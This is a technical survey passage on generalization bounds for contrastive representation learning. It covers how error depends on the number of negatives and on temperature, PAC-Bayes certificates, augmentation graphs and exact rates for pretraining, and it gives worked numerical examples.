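In 2019 Saunshi, Plevrakis and colleagues measured the change in the margins by its Euclidean length. If each of the $m$ margins changes by $\varepsilon$, this length is $\varepsilon\sqrt m$, which adds a factor of $\sqrt m$ to the bound. The complexity term multiplied by this factor can contribute another $\sqrt m$. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the overall rate as $m/\sqrt n$.

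Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, instead measured movement by the largest change in any single margin. If no margin changes by more than $\varepsilon$, each exponential changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, and so does their sum. The logarithm of the sum therefore changes by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever $m$ is. A factor of $\log m$ remains in the bound because the proof still has to control the encoder on all $nm$ comparisons at once. The rate is $\log m/\sqrt n$, and Lei and colleagues left open whether the logarithm can be removed.

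Practitioners prefer large $m$. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match photographs with their captions, used 32,768 negatives. A bound that grows with $m$ does not justify using so many negatives, but it does not contradict the practice either, since an upper bound may be loose and the gap is only one part of performance.

### Inner and outer error

Li and colleagues changed the target. They compare the training loss with the loss that an encoder would have against the whole population of negatives:

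$$\mathcal L_\infty(f)=\mathbb E_{x,x^+}\left[\tau\log\,\mathbb E_{x^-}\exp\left(\frac{s(x,x^-)-s(x,x^+)}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

Here $s(x,x')$ is the inner product $f(x)^\top f(x')$. The training loss $\hat{\mathcal L}_m$ replaces the outer expectation with an average over $n$ positive pairs and the inner expectation with an average over $m$ negatives. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss leaves the positive out of the denominator, which makes little difference when $m$ is large.

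Because the logarithm is concave, a finite sample of negatives underestimates the loss on average. Suppose that one negative in a hundred is hard, meaning that it is as similar to the anchor as the positive is, so that its exponential equals 1, and that the exponential of every other negative is 0.01. With $\tau=1$, the population loss is $\log 0.0199=-3.917$. With $m=100$ negatives per anchor, more than a third of the anchors get no hard negative, and the expected training loss is $-4.035$, which is too low by 0.118. With $m=10{,}000$, the gap is only 0.0012.

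The total gap therefore has two sources:

$$\big|\mathcal L_\infty-\hat{\mathcal L}_m\big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\big|\mathcal L_\infty-\mathbb E\hat{\mathcal L}_m\big|}_{\text{inner error}}+\underbrace{\big|\mathbb E\hat{\mathcal L}_m-\hat{\mathcal L}_m\big|}_{\text{outer error}} .$$

This split applies when every anchor has its own $m$ negatives, which Li and colleagues call the supervised setting, because labels tell the researcher which samples are unrelated. To bound the inner error, they rewrite the logarithm as a minimum over a single number $\mu$:

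$$\tau\log\mathbb E\,e^{\Delta/\tau}=\min_\mu\left\{\mu+\tau\,\mathbb E\,e^{(\Delta-\mu)/\tau}\right\}-\tau,\qquad \Delta=s(x,x^-)-s(x,x^+).$$

Estimating the logarithm from $m$ negatives is now a one-parameter learning problem. The function in braces is strongly convex in $\mu$ on the relevant range, so replacing one negative changes the minimiser only slightly. A standard stability argument then gives an inner error of order $1/m$, the same rate as in the example. Adding the outer error, of order $1/\sqrt n$, gives a total error of order $1/m+1/\sqrt n$.

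In their self-supervised setting, all anchors share one pool of $m$ negatives. If the pool has too few hard negatives, the loss is too low for every anchor, so averaging over anchors doesn't remove the error. The inner error is then of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the total error is of order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$.

With $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and all constants set to 1, the rates give these values:

| Rate | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ |
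|---|---|---|
| $m/\sqrt n$ (2019) | 0.1 | 10 |
| $\log m/\sqrt n$ (2023) | 0.0046 | 0.0092 |
| $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$ (2026, shared negatives) | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| $1/m+1/\sqrt n$ (2026, separate negatives) | 0.011 | 0.0011 |

As $m$ increases, the 2023 rate doubles, while both 2026 rates fall by about a factor of ten. For shared negatives, the newer rate is still slightly above the 2023 one at $m=10{,}000$. The rates bound different distances, so this is not a defect. The older papers took $\mathbb E\hat{\mathcal L}_m$ as the population risk, so they bounded only the outer error, and their target changes with $m$. The 2026 rates bound the distance to a fixed target with infinitely many negatives. The $m$-negative loss gets closer to that target as $m$ grows, but the theorem does not imply that the outer error shrinks.

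The paper makes some progress on the older question. For separate negatives, its bound on the outer error does not contain $m$, even in a logarithm, but it does depend on the total number of weights in the network.

### From the loss to retrieval

A low value of $\mathcal L_\infty$ has a direct meaning for retrieval. Let $\mathcal E(s)$ be the probability that the score $s$ ranks a random positive above a random negative for the same anchor, with ties counting half. Li and colleagues show that a score minimises the loss exactly when

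$$s(x,x')=\tau\log\frac{p^+(x'\mid x)}{p^-(x'\mid x)}+g(x)$$

for some function $g$, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the densities of positives and negatives. This score ranks candidates by how much likelier they are as positives than as negatives, and no ranking has a higher $\mathcal E$. Ryu and colleagues had already proved such a consistency result for InfoNCE. The new part is a bound for scores that fall short of the minimum:

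$$\mathcal E^*-\mathcal E(s)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\tau}\big(\mathcal L_\infty(s)-\mathcal L_\infty^*\big)} ,$$

where the stars mark the best values that any score can reach. The square root makes this demanding. To guarantee retrieval within 5 percentage points of the optimum, the excess loss must be below $0.00125\,\tau$.

The optimum is also taken over all scoring functions, but an encoder with $k$ outputs can produce only inner products of $k$-dimensional vectors. The difference is an approximation error, which the paper treats as negligible for a sufficiently expressive network.

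The usefulness of the result depends on what a positive is. If $x$ is a photograph and $x^+$ its caption, retrieving the positive is a task people care about. If $x^+$ is another augmentation of $x$, good retrieval means recognising that both come from the same original. In the 50-sign example, the useful and the useless encoder have the same $\mathcal E$, about 0.9995, although a probe on the useless one does no better than chance.

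To test the predicted role of $m$, Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million captioned images. All anchors shared a pool of $m$ negatives, with $m$ ranging from 1% to 100% of $n$. Accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval on two collections of captioned photographs improved with $m$ and then levelled off. The theory predicts levelling off where its two error terms balance, which is around $m=n$ for shared negatives and $m=\sqrt n$ for separate ones. In the experiments, performance levelled off between $\sqrt n$ and $n$, closer to $n$. Li and colleagues infer that the true dependence on $m$ is better than $1/\sqrt m$. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured performance on later tasks and not the gap that the theorem bounds. The negatives also came from the same data set as the positive pairs, whereas the theorem assumes that they are independent.

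### Similarity search and the cost of a low temperature

Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, gives the value of InfoNCE at finite $m$ a concrete meaning. Take a query $x$ and $m$ items that played no part in training. A randomised search picks item $x'$ with probability proportional to $e^{s(x,x')/\tau}$, where $s$ is again the cosine. An ideal search would pick it with probability proportional to $w(x,x')$, the density of $x'$ as a positive of $x$ divided by its density in the data. Up to the constant $\log m$, the population InfoNCE loss differs from the expected cross-entropy between the two searches by at most

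$$\frac{4}{\tau m}\,\mathbb E\big[w(x,x')^2\big]+\log\left(1+\frac{e^{2/\tau}}{m}\right).$$

With $\tau=0.5$ and $m=10{,}000$, the second term is 0.005. The first can be large when augmentations rarely overlap. If there are $N=50{,}000$ equally likely originals whose augmentations never coincide, $w$ equals $N$ for two augmentations of the same original and 0 otherwise, so $\mathbb E[w^2]=N$ and the first term is 40. The loss can vary by only about 8 at this temperature, so the bound gives no information.

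Whiteley also bounds the inner error for separate negatives, with much better constants than Li and colleagues. For vectors of length 1 and $\tau=0.5$, Li and colleagues' bound is about $8{,}900{,}000/m$ and Whiteley's is about $180/m$ in the same units. At $m=10{,}000$, the bounds are 890 and 0.018. But at $\tau=0.1$, which is within the common temperature range of 0.07 to 0.5, even Whiteley's constant is about $3\times10^{15}$. Sharper algebra cannot fully solve this problem, because Whiteley constructs an example in which the error does grow exponentially in $1/\tau$ once $m$ is large.

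For the outer error, the paper again considers how much the loss changes when the encoder changes. The 2023 proof uses the largest change over the negatives, which ignores the fact that the loss averages over them. The resulting bounds contain the largest norm of any input, which keeps growing with $m$ when the data are unbounded. Whiteley's bound instead contains an average over the negatives, which converges to a limit. However, this average is a power mean, with exponent $2/\tau$ on the norms when $\tau<1$. At $\tau=0.1$ it averages twentieth powers, so a few unusually large inputs can dominate it.

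### When tuples share samples

Independent tuples are a convenient fiction. In practice, researchers build them from a fixed pool of data and reuse its samples.

A U-statistic is the average of a function over all the tuples that can be formed from a pool of points. Its terms depend on each other, but statisticians have studied such averages since the 1940s. As a rule of thumb, a pool of $n_L$ points behaves like the roughly $n_L/m$ disjoint tuples of $m$ points it could be cut into. Needing on the order of $m$ points therefore means needing a constant number of independent tuples.

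Nong and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, apply this to labelled pools with $r$ classes, where negatives must come from a different class than the anchor. Their 2025 estimator forms a separate U-statistic for each class and adds these up, weighted by class frequency. The original analysis required every class to be accurate at once. If the rarest class has probability $\rho_{\min}$ and the commonest $\rho_{\max}$, the number of labelled points had to be of order

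$$\max\left(\frac1{\rho_{\min}},\,\frac{m}{1-\rho_{\max}}\right).$$

But a large error on a rare class adds little to the total loss. The 2026 paper uses this to reduce the requirement to $\max(r,m)$, provided that no class makes up more than half the data and $n_L$ is at least of order $m^2$. With 100 classes, the rarest of which has probability 1 in 100,000, and $m=10$, the leading term falls from 100,000 to 100. Both figures omit logarithms and the complexity of the network.

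A second estimator needs about $m/(1-c)^2$ points, where $c$ is the probability that at least one of $m$ random negatives belongs to the anchor's class. For $m=100$, the factor $1/(1-c)^2$ increases the number of points by about 2% with 10,000 equal classes, and multiplies it by more than a billion with 10 equal classes. Both estimators use labels to exclude negatives from the anchor's class, so they don't apply directly to unlabelled pretraining.

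Augmentations introduce another dependence, between altered versions of the same sample. In *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026) ask whether it is better to apply all $q$ augmentations to all $n$ samples, or to avoid this dependence by splitting the samples into $q$ groups and applying one augmentation to each group. Their encoder projects fixed features onto the $k$ directions that the augmentations change least, and they bound the angle between the estimated and true subspaces.

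Their bound for pooling is never worse than their bound for splitting. It is better by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ with about $d$ random masks, and by $\sqrt q$ with noise on individual pixels if the network layer is wide enough. Dependence can even help when each augmentation removes a different object and no two of these objects appear in the same picture. A picture changed by one augmentation is then unchanged by the others, so part of the random variation cancels.

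These results compare two upper bounds, and experiments on handwritten digits support the comparisons. The problem has no negative samples, so the result does not bound a contrastive loss. Fleissner and colleagues also warn against increasing $q$ indefinitely, because a set of masks that covers every pixel leaves no direction undisturbed.

### Certificates for a trained network

The rates so far omit constants that can be enormous. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024) calculated numerical values for bounds in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*. A PAC-Bayes bound penalises a network for how far training moved it, rather than for everything its architecture could represent. The researcher first fixes a probability distribution $P$ over the weights, without using the data that will enter the bound. Training then produces another distribution, $Q$, and the penalty is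 the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which is zero if the two coincide.

To handle the dependence between terms that share a batch, the authors ask how much the SimCLR loss can change if someone swaps one image for another. In a batch of $b$ pairs, the image's own term changes by at most $4/\tau$, and each of the other $b-1$ terms by at most $\log\frac{b-1+e^{2/\tau}}{b}$. If $C$ is the total of these changes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

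$$\mathcal L(Q)\le\hat{\mathcal L}(Q)+C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

As $b$ grows, $C$ levels off at $4/\tau+e^{2/\tau}-1$, so here too the bound does not grow indefinitely with the number of negatives. Temperature affects $C$ far more, raising it at $b=250$ from about 10 when $\tau=1$ to about 1,140 when $\tau=0.2$. A second certificate replaces the sum over negatives with its expected value plus a safety margin, and works better at low temperatures.

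The experiment used a 7-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with $b=250$ and $\delta=0.04$. The last two rows are for a linear probe on the output of the projection head.

| | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.7$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR loss on test images | 4.945 | 4.640 | 4.257 | 2.708 |
| Certificate from swapping images | 5.203 | 5.328 | 6.269 | 43.779 |
| Certificate from expected values | 5.537 | 5.491 | 5.492 | 6.223 |
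| Best earlier type of bound | 7.095 | 7.556 | 7.959 | 9.446 |
| Probe cross-entropy | 1.903 | 1.837 | 1.797 | 1.755 |
| Probe accuracy | 48.7% | 57.1% | 62.1% | 66.8% |

At $\tau=1$ the best certificate is only 0.26 above the test loss, which is close for a neural network. A collapsed encoder has a loss of $\log 250=5.52$ at every temperature. The best certificate is well below this at $\tau=1$ but only just below it at $\tau=0.5$. At $\tau=0.2$, where the probe is most accurate, the certificate is 6.22, so it does not rule out collapse.

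van Elst and Ghoshdastidar also certify how often the encoder places a negative closer to the anchor than the positive. This count changes little when one image changes, whatever the temperature. At $\tau=0.2$ the test value is 2.0% and the certificate 9.3%, which is informative.

Their bound on the probe's cross-entropy is much weaker. It is 4.03 at $\tau=0.7$ and 4.61 at $\tau=0.2$, compared with 12.59 for the best previous bound. A probe that ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\log 10=2.30$, so the bound does not guarantee that the trained probe does better than guessing, even though the trained probe works.

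To get the good certificates, the researchers trained the centre of $P$ on 40,000 of the 50,000 training images and computed the bound on the other 10,000. The divergence between $Q$ and $P$ was only about 13, so nearly all the learning happened while training the centre of $P$, which the bound does not penalise. The certificates are valid, but they resemble an evaluation on held-out images more than an explanation of why the first 40,000 were enough.

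### How many comparisons fix a representation

Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, obtain matching upper and lower bounds by posing a different problem. There is a fixed set of $n$ data points. Each training example is a labelled triplet, which states whether $y$ or $z$ is closer to $x$. The learner places the points in $k$ dimensions and must predict the answers for new triplets. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of triplets that it needs for a given accuracy is

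$$\min(nk,\,n^2).$$

The upper bound comes from counting sign patterns. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the answer to a triplet is the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the $nk$ coordinates of the points. A classical theorem limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials in $nk$ variables can produce. Once the number of triplets is well above $nk$, most conceivable lists of answers match no placement of the points, so the answers already seen constrain the rest. For 50,000 images and $k=128$, $nk$ is 6.4 million, while there are about $6\times10^{13}$ possible triplets.

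With $m$ negatives per example, the upper bound gains a factor of only $\log(m+1)$. If the farther point is always at least $1+\alpha$ times as far away as the nearer one, the number of examples required lies between $n/\alpha$ and $n/\alpha^2$, up to logarithms, and no longer depends on $k$. *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (2026) later studied this case. Alon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on four image collections and found that the theory predicted the error rate well for a given number of triplets.

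This theorem covers unseen triplets drawn from the same 50,000 images. It does not extend to a new photograph, because the learner has not assigned it a representation.

### Where the architecture enters

Alon and colleagues assume only that the network can put the $n$ points wherever it likes, so their bound is the same for every architecture that can do this. In the other uniform bounds, the architecture enters through the complexity term. For Li and colleagues, the main part of the outer error is of order

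$$B\sqrt{\frac{P\log n}{n}},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $B$ the largest possible score. The logarithm also contains the depth and the sizes of the weight matrices. Seven layers of width $M=1{,}000$ have about 7 million weights. With a million samples and $B=1$, the expression is then about 10 before any hidden constant, although the loss can only range from $-2$ to 2. Extra layers make it worse. $P$ grows in proportion to depth, and $B$ may grow exponentially: if each layer can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.2, $B$ is about 13 for 7 layers and 165 for 14. Whiteley likewise notes that the number of weights can make the bound vacuous for large networks.

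Other measures of complexity penalize depth less. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) describes how theorists reduced an exponential dependence on depth to a square-root dependence, using the fact that scaling a ReLU network's input scales its output. The resulting bounds still grow with depth, but more slowly. PAC-Bayes certificates can be lower for a deeper network, but this has only been measured on particular trained networks.

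Depth could reduce the approximation error if a deep encoder can get closer to the ideal score than a shallow one or a kernel method can. None of these papers calculates that error for different depths. Proving that deep networks do better than kernel methods would also require a lower bound on the loss of kernel methods, in addition to a small upper bound on the loss of a deep network.

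## From pretraining loss to error on a later task

Theorists have tried several assumptions to link a low pretraining loss to a low probe error. The older assumptions allow short proofs but fit real augmentations badly. Later work uses weaker assumptions, which are harder to check.

### Positives from the same hidden class

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar, Plevrakis, Saunshi and others, 2019), the paper whose bound grows with $m$, made the first such assumption. Every input comes from a latent (unrecorded) class, such as "dog". A class $c$ is drawn with probability $\rho(c)$, and the anchor and the positive are drawn independently from that class. The negative comes from a class drawn afresh from $\rho$. The later task is to tell two of these same classes apart.

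With one negative, the pretraining loss is

$$\mathcal L(f)=\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\big],\qquad \ell(v)=\max(0,1-v).$$

Let $\mu_c$ be the average representation of class $c$. A simple probe, the mean classifier, decides between two classes by checking which average has the larger inner product with $f(x)$. Because $\ell$ is convex, replacing $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by their class averages cannot raise the loss:

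$$\mathcal L(f)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)\big].$$

With probability $\pi=\sum_c\rho(c)^2$, the negative comes from the anchor's own class. The two averages then cancel, and $\ell(0)=1$. In all other cases the right-hand side is the loss of the mean classifier on the task of separating $c^+$ from $c^-$. If $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ is the average of that loss over tasks, then $\mathcal L\ge\pi+(1-\pi)\mathcal L_{\mathrm{mean}}$, or

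$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{mean}}(f)\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal L(f)-\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With ten equally common classes, $\pi=0.1$, so a pretraining loss of 0.19 guarantees an average probe loss of at most 0.1. The average error rate is also at most 0.1, since $\ell$ is at least 1 on every mistake. For an encoder trained on a finite sample, the generalisation gap divided by $1-\pi$ is added to the bound. The guarantee only covers the average over tasks. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so an average of 0.1 allows four pairs to have a loss of 1, the loss of a probe that always outputs zero.

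Negatives from the anchor's own class have a cost. Write $\mathcal L_=$ for the pretraining loss when the classes coincide and $\mathcal L_{\ne}$ for the loss when they differ. The bound becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{mean}}\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\ne}+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(\mathcal L_=-1).$$

The loss $\mathcal L_=$ is at least 1 for every encoder, and Arora and colleagues show that it exceeds 1 by at most a constant times a measure of the spread within classes. The weight on this excess is 1 for two equally likely classes, $1/9$ for ten and $1/999$ for a thousand.

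With few classes, choosing an encoder by its pretraining loss can lead to a much worse classifier. Take two equal classes and an encoder that outputs $(\pm1,\pm3)$, where the first sign gives the class and the second is an independent coin flip. The mean classifier makes no mistakes on these outputs and has zero loss. Yet the encoder's pretraining loss is 4.75, because the coin flips often put a negative closer than the positive. An encoder that returns zero for every input has a pretraining loss of 1, so a learner choosing between the two by this loss would take the collapsed one. Arora and colleagues use a counterexample to rule out any general guarantee that contrastive learning competes with the best encoder in the set. They prove a weaker guarantee for when the representations of each class are well concentrated.

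They also found that adding negatives beyond some threshold can hurt. With ten equally likely classes and $m=10$, at least one negative shares the anchor's class 65% of the time. However, the survey *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that large $m$ improved later performance in practice. The results conflict partly because the later task in the theoretical set-up has $m+1$ classes and so gets harder as $m$ grows. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) therefore uses classification among all the latent classes as the later task, whatever $m$ is.

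The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Two crops of one photograph resemble each other far more than two photographs of dogs do, so an anchor and its positive are not independent draws from the class "dog". *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the latent classes finer, for example one specific type of car. Finer classes make the assumption more plausible and also lower $\pi$. But the guarantee covers only the task of telling latent classes apart, so changing the classes changes the task. In the extreme case where every photograph is its own class, the independence assumption holds exactly, but the guarantee is then that a probe can tell one photograph from another, which is nearly always possible even with the useless encoder in the 50-sign example.

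### The augmentation graph

HaoChen and colleagues replace the independence assumption with one about a graph whose nodes are all possible augmented inputs. The weight of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that a random original input, augmented twice, gives $x$ and then $x'$. Images of two very different French bulldogs may share no edge, but a chain of images of intermediate bulldogs can still connect them. They assume that edges between different classes are rare and that the graph does not split into too many loosely connected pieces.

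A graph with four nodes shows why this helps. Let $a$ and $b$ be pictures of dogs, and $c$ and $d$ pictures of cats. Suppose that 40% of originals produce $a$ or $b$, 40% produce $c$ or $d$, 10% produce $a$ or $c$, and 10% produce $b$ or $d$, always with equal chances. Each picture then has probability $p_x=1/4$. Dividing every edge weight $w_{xx'}$ by $\sqrt{p_xp_{x'}}$ gives the normalised matrix

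$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4&0.1&0\\0.4&0.5&0&0.1\\0.1&0&0.5&0.4\\0&0.1&0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Eigenvector, in the order $a,b,c,d$ | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 1 |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | 0.8 |
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 0.2 |
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | 0 |

The second eigenvector separates the dogs from the cats, although nobody supplied a label. Training finds it because the spectral contrastive loss is a matrix approximation in disguise. Expanding the square gives

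$$\sum_{x,x'}\Big(\bar A_{xx'}-\sqrt{p_xp_{x'}}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\Big)^2=\sum_{x,x'}\bar A_{xx'}^2+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SC}}(f),$$

and the first sum on the right does not depend on $f$. Minimising the loss therefore means approximating $\bar A$ as well as $k$ outputs allow, and the best approximation uses the $k$ leading eigenvectors. For $k=2$ the encoder sends both dogs to $(1,\,0.894)$ and both cats to $(1,\,-0.894)$, up to a rotation. Its loss is $-(1^2+0.8^2)=-1.64$, against $-1$ for the best collapsed encoder. A probe that reads the second coordinate labels all four pictures correctly.

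If we swap the proportions, 40% of originals produce $a$ or $c$, 40% produce $b$ or $d$, and the two same-class pairs get 10% each. For example, $a$ and $c$ might show an animal on grass, and $b$ and $d$ an animal on a sofa. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8 is now $(1,-1,1,-1)$. An encoder with $k=2$ therefore sorts the pictures by background, and a probe for dogs and cats does no better than chance. With $k=3$ the encoder also includes the class eigenvector. HaoChen and colleagues prove more generally that the probe error is small if few edges cross between classes and $k$ exceeds the number of nearly disconnected pieces. The classes need not match the pieces one to one. For example, every breed could form its own piece while the later task is to tell dogs from cats.

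A random walk that steps from a picture to another augmentation of the same original shows the difference from the latent-class assumption. Two steps after starting at $a$ in the first graph, the walk is at $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities 42%, 40%, 10% and 8%. It is almost equally likely to be at either dog, and it is at one of them 82% of the time. HaoChen and colleagues need the walk to mix within a class before it mixes across classes, however many steps that takes. Arora and colleagues need the distribution after a single step to depend on the starting picture only through its class.

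These results concern the population graph, but a researcher has only $n$ original pictures. If no two of them can produce the same augmented picture, the graph built from the training set falls into $n$ separate pieces. The eigenvalue 1 then occurs $n$ times, and the leading eigenvectors can combine the pieces in any way, regardless of class. Saunshi and colleagues found that real photographs come close to this case. HaoChen and colleagues restrict the encoder to a limited set of networks and use standard generalisation bounds to relate the loss on the sample to the loss on the population, without showing that the two graphs are close. This is legitimate, but the guarantee then depends on the complexity of the network and on connections in the population graph that nobody can inspect.

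### Keeping what one view reveals about the other

In classical statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest. Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced an approximate version of sufficiency for contrastive learning in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*. Lin and Mei (2025) developed it further in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*. According to Tinati and Tu, Lin and Mei bound the error on the later task by a sufficiency loss and show that SimCLR pretraining controls this loss.

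One can see how such a bound arises from InfoNCE with unlimited negatives, the loss $\mathcal L_\infty$ of the previous section. An encoder implicitly makes a guess about the positive:

$$q_f(x'\mid x)=\frac{p(x')\,e^{s(x,x')/\tau}}{\mathbb E_{x^-}\,e^{s(x,x^-)/\tau}},\qquad \frac{\mathcal L_\infty(f)-\mathcal L_\infty^*}{\tau}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^+(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,q_f(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

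The excess loss is therefore the average divergence between the true distribution of positives and the guess. Suppose that augmentation never changes the label $y$, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. To predict it, average $y(x')$ over the guess $q_f(\cdot\mid x)$. The resulting prediction $h(x)$ uses $x$ only through $f(x)$. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the root of half the divergence,

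$$\mathbb E\big[(h(x)-y(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal L_\infty(f)-\mathcal L_\infty^*}{2\tau}.$$

An excess loss of $0.02\,\tau$ guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.01. The argument uses no latent classes or graph. If the augmentation sometimes changes the label, that adds a second error.

The drawback is that $\mathcal L_\infty^*$ is the best loss over all scores, including those that no encoder with $k$ outputs can produce. In the 50-sign example, the best score recognises all fifty signs, so an encoder that records only ten has an excess loss of at least $40\,\tau\log 2$, or about $27.7\,\tau$. The bound on the squared error is then at least 13.9, although a sensible prediction of a 0–1 label has an error of at most 1. The bound is therefore too large to show that either the useful encoder or the useless one works, whereas a bound based on the value of the loss alone might wrongly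 certify the useless one. The prediction $h$ also need not be linear in $f(x)$, so even a small bound does not guarantee that a linear probe will work.

Oko and colleagues apply the theory to images paired with text, under a model in which a hierarchy of hidden variables generates both. They prove that transformers can efficiently approximate the required functions by imitating belief propagation, an algorithm that passes messages between neighbouring variables in the hierarchy. From this they derive sample-size guarantees. The result shows that transformers are good enough for such data, but not whether a method without attention would need more samples.

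### Maximum likelihood with hidden variables

In *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) fit a probability model with hidden variables to the unlabelled data by maximum likelihood rather than with a contrastive loss. They then fit a predictor on the labelled data. They assume an informativeness condition, which requires, roughly, that a model that nearly reproduces the distribution of the observed data also nearly recovers how the hidden variables relate to the data, up to a symmetry such as rotation.

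A factor model is the standard example. Each input mixes $k$ hidden factors, and the label depends on the same factors:

$$x=Ah+\mu,\qquad y=\beta^\top h+\nu,$$

where $h$ holds $k$ independent standard normal variables, $A$ is a $d\times k$ matrix, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are noise, with $\mu\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d)$. The covariance of $x$ is $I+AA^\top$, so unlabelled data reveal $AA^\top$. This fixes $A$ up to a rotation of the factors, and the probe can absorb the rotation into $\beta$. Pretraining thus reduces a regression on $d$ inputs to one on $k$ features.

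The condition fails when the unlabelled distribution contains no information about the hidden variable. If $x$ is a uniformly random list of signs and one of them is the label, every choice of which sign is the label gives the data the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood cannot identify the right one, even from infinitely many samples.

### Exact rates

All the guarantees so far are upper bounds. Tinati and Tu calculate the limit of the error itself for pretraining on $n$ unlabelled samples followed by least-squares regression on $n_L$ labelled ones.

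Rotations keep the weights $W$ of a linear encoder $f(x)=Wx$ from converging, so the analysis uses $W^\top W$, which rotations don't change. Treating all rotated versions of $W$ as one point is called taking the quotient by the symmetry. If a unique $W^\top W$ minimises the population loss, the estimate converges to it with random errors of order $1/\sqrt n$. The least-squares predictor with the smallest coefficients is also the same for every rotated version of $W$, so the test risk depends on $W$ only through $W^\top W$.

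Two sources of error remain in the limit. Fitting the probe costs $\sigma^2d_{\mathrm{eff}}/n_L$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that no predictor can remove and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of independent features, normally $k$. In addition, the learned features are slightly off, so part of the target lies outside what any probe on them can express. That part has size $1/\sqrt n$, and its square is of order $1/n$. If $R$ is the expected squared error on a new example and the ratio $n/n_L$ stays fixed as both grow,

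$$n_L\,(R-\sigma^2)\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma^2d_{\mathrm{eff}}+\frac{n_L}{n}\,\Delta .$$

The random quantity $\Delta$ depends on the pretraining loss, the data and the task. Training on the labels alone gives the limit $\sigma^2d_{\mathrm{base}}$, where $d_{\mathrm{base}}$ counts the free directions when the encoder and the probe are both unknown. On average, and under a technical condition, pretraining therefore wins when

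$$\frac n{n_L}\;>\;\frac{\mathbb E[\Delta]}{\sigma^2\,(d_{\mathrm{base}}-d_{\mathrm{eff}})} .$$

The factor model allows a full calculation. Take $d=100$ and $k=5$, let the columns of $A$ be perpendicular and of length 1, and let $\lVert\beta\rVert^2=2$ and $\nu$ have variance 1. Then $\sigma^2=2$, half of it from $\nu$ and half because $x$ reveals the factors only imperfectly. The mean of $\Delta$ is $\tfrac12\lVert\beta\rVert^2(d-k)=95$. To leading order, the average excess risk $R-\sigma^2$ is

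$$\frac{10}{n_L}+\frac{95}{n}\quad\text{with pretraining,}\qquad \frac{200}{n_L}\quad\text{from labels alone.}$$

With $n_L=1{,}000$, labels alone give an excess risk of 0.200. The last column of the table shows the bound that Ge and colleagues proved for this model, without its constants and logarithms.

| Unlabelled samples $n$ | Excess risk with pretraining | Bound of Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
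| 400 | 0.248 | 80 |
| 500 | 0.200 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0195 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0101 | 0.052 |

Pretraining helps once there are more than 500 unlabelled samples, half the number of labelled ones. The threshold is this low because the features that pretraining must find are the same ones that regression on the labels would have to fit, so $d-k$ cancels. Going from 10,000 unlabelled samples to a million only halves the excess risk, and no number of them can reduce it below 0.010.

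Always predicting $y=0$ gives an excess risk of 1. The older bound is correct, but it only falls below 1 at about 33,000 unlabelled samples, so it would badly mislead anyone using it to plan a study. It also grows far too quickly with signal strength. Doubling the length of $\beta$ multiplies the exact pretraining term by 4 and the corresponding term in the bound by more than 50,000. Tinati and Tu likewise find that, in a linear contrastive model, a bound by Cabannes and colleagues (2023) is too large by a factor of $k$.

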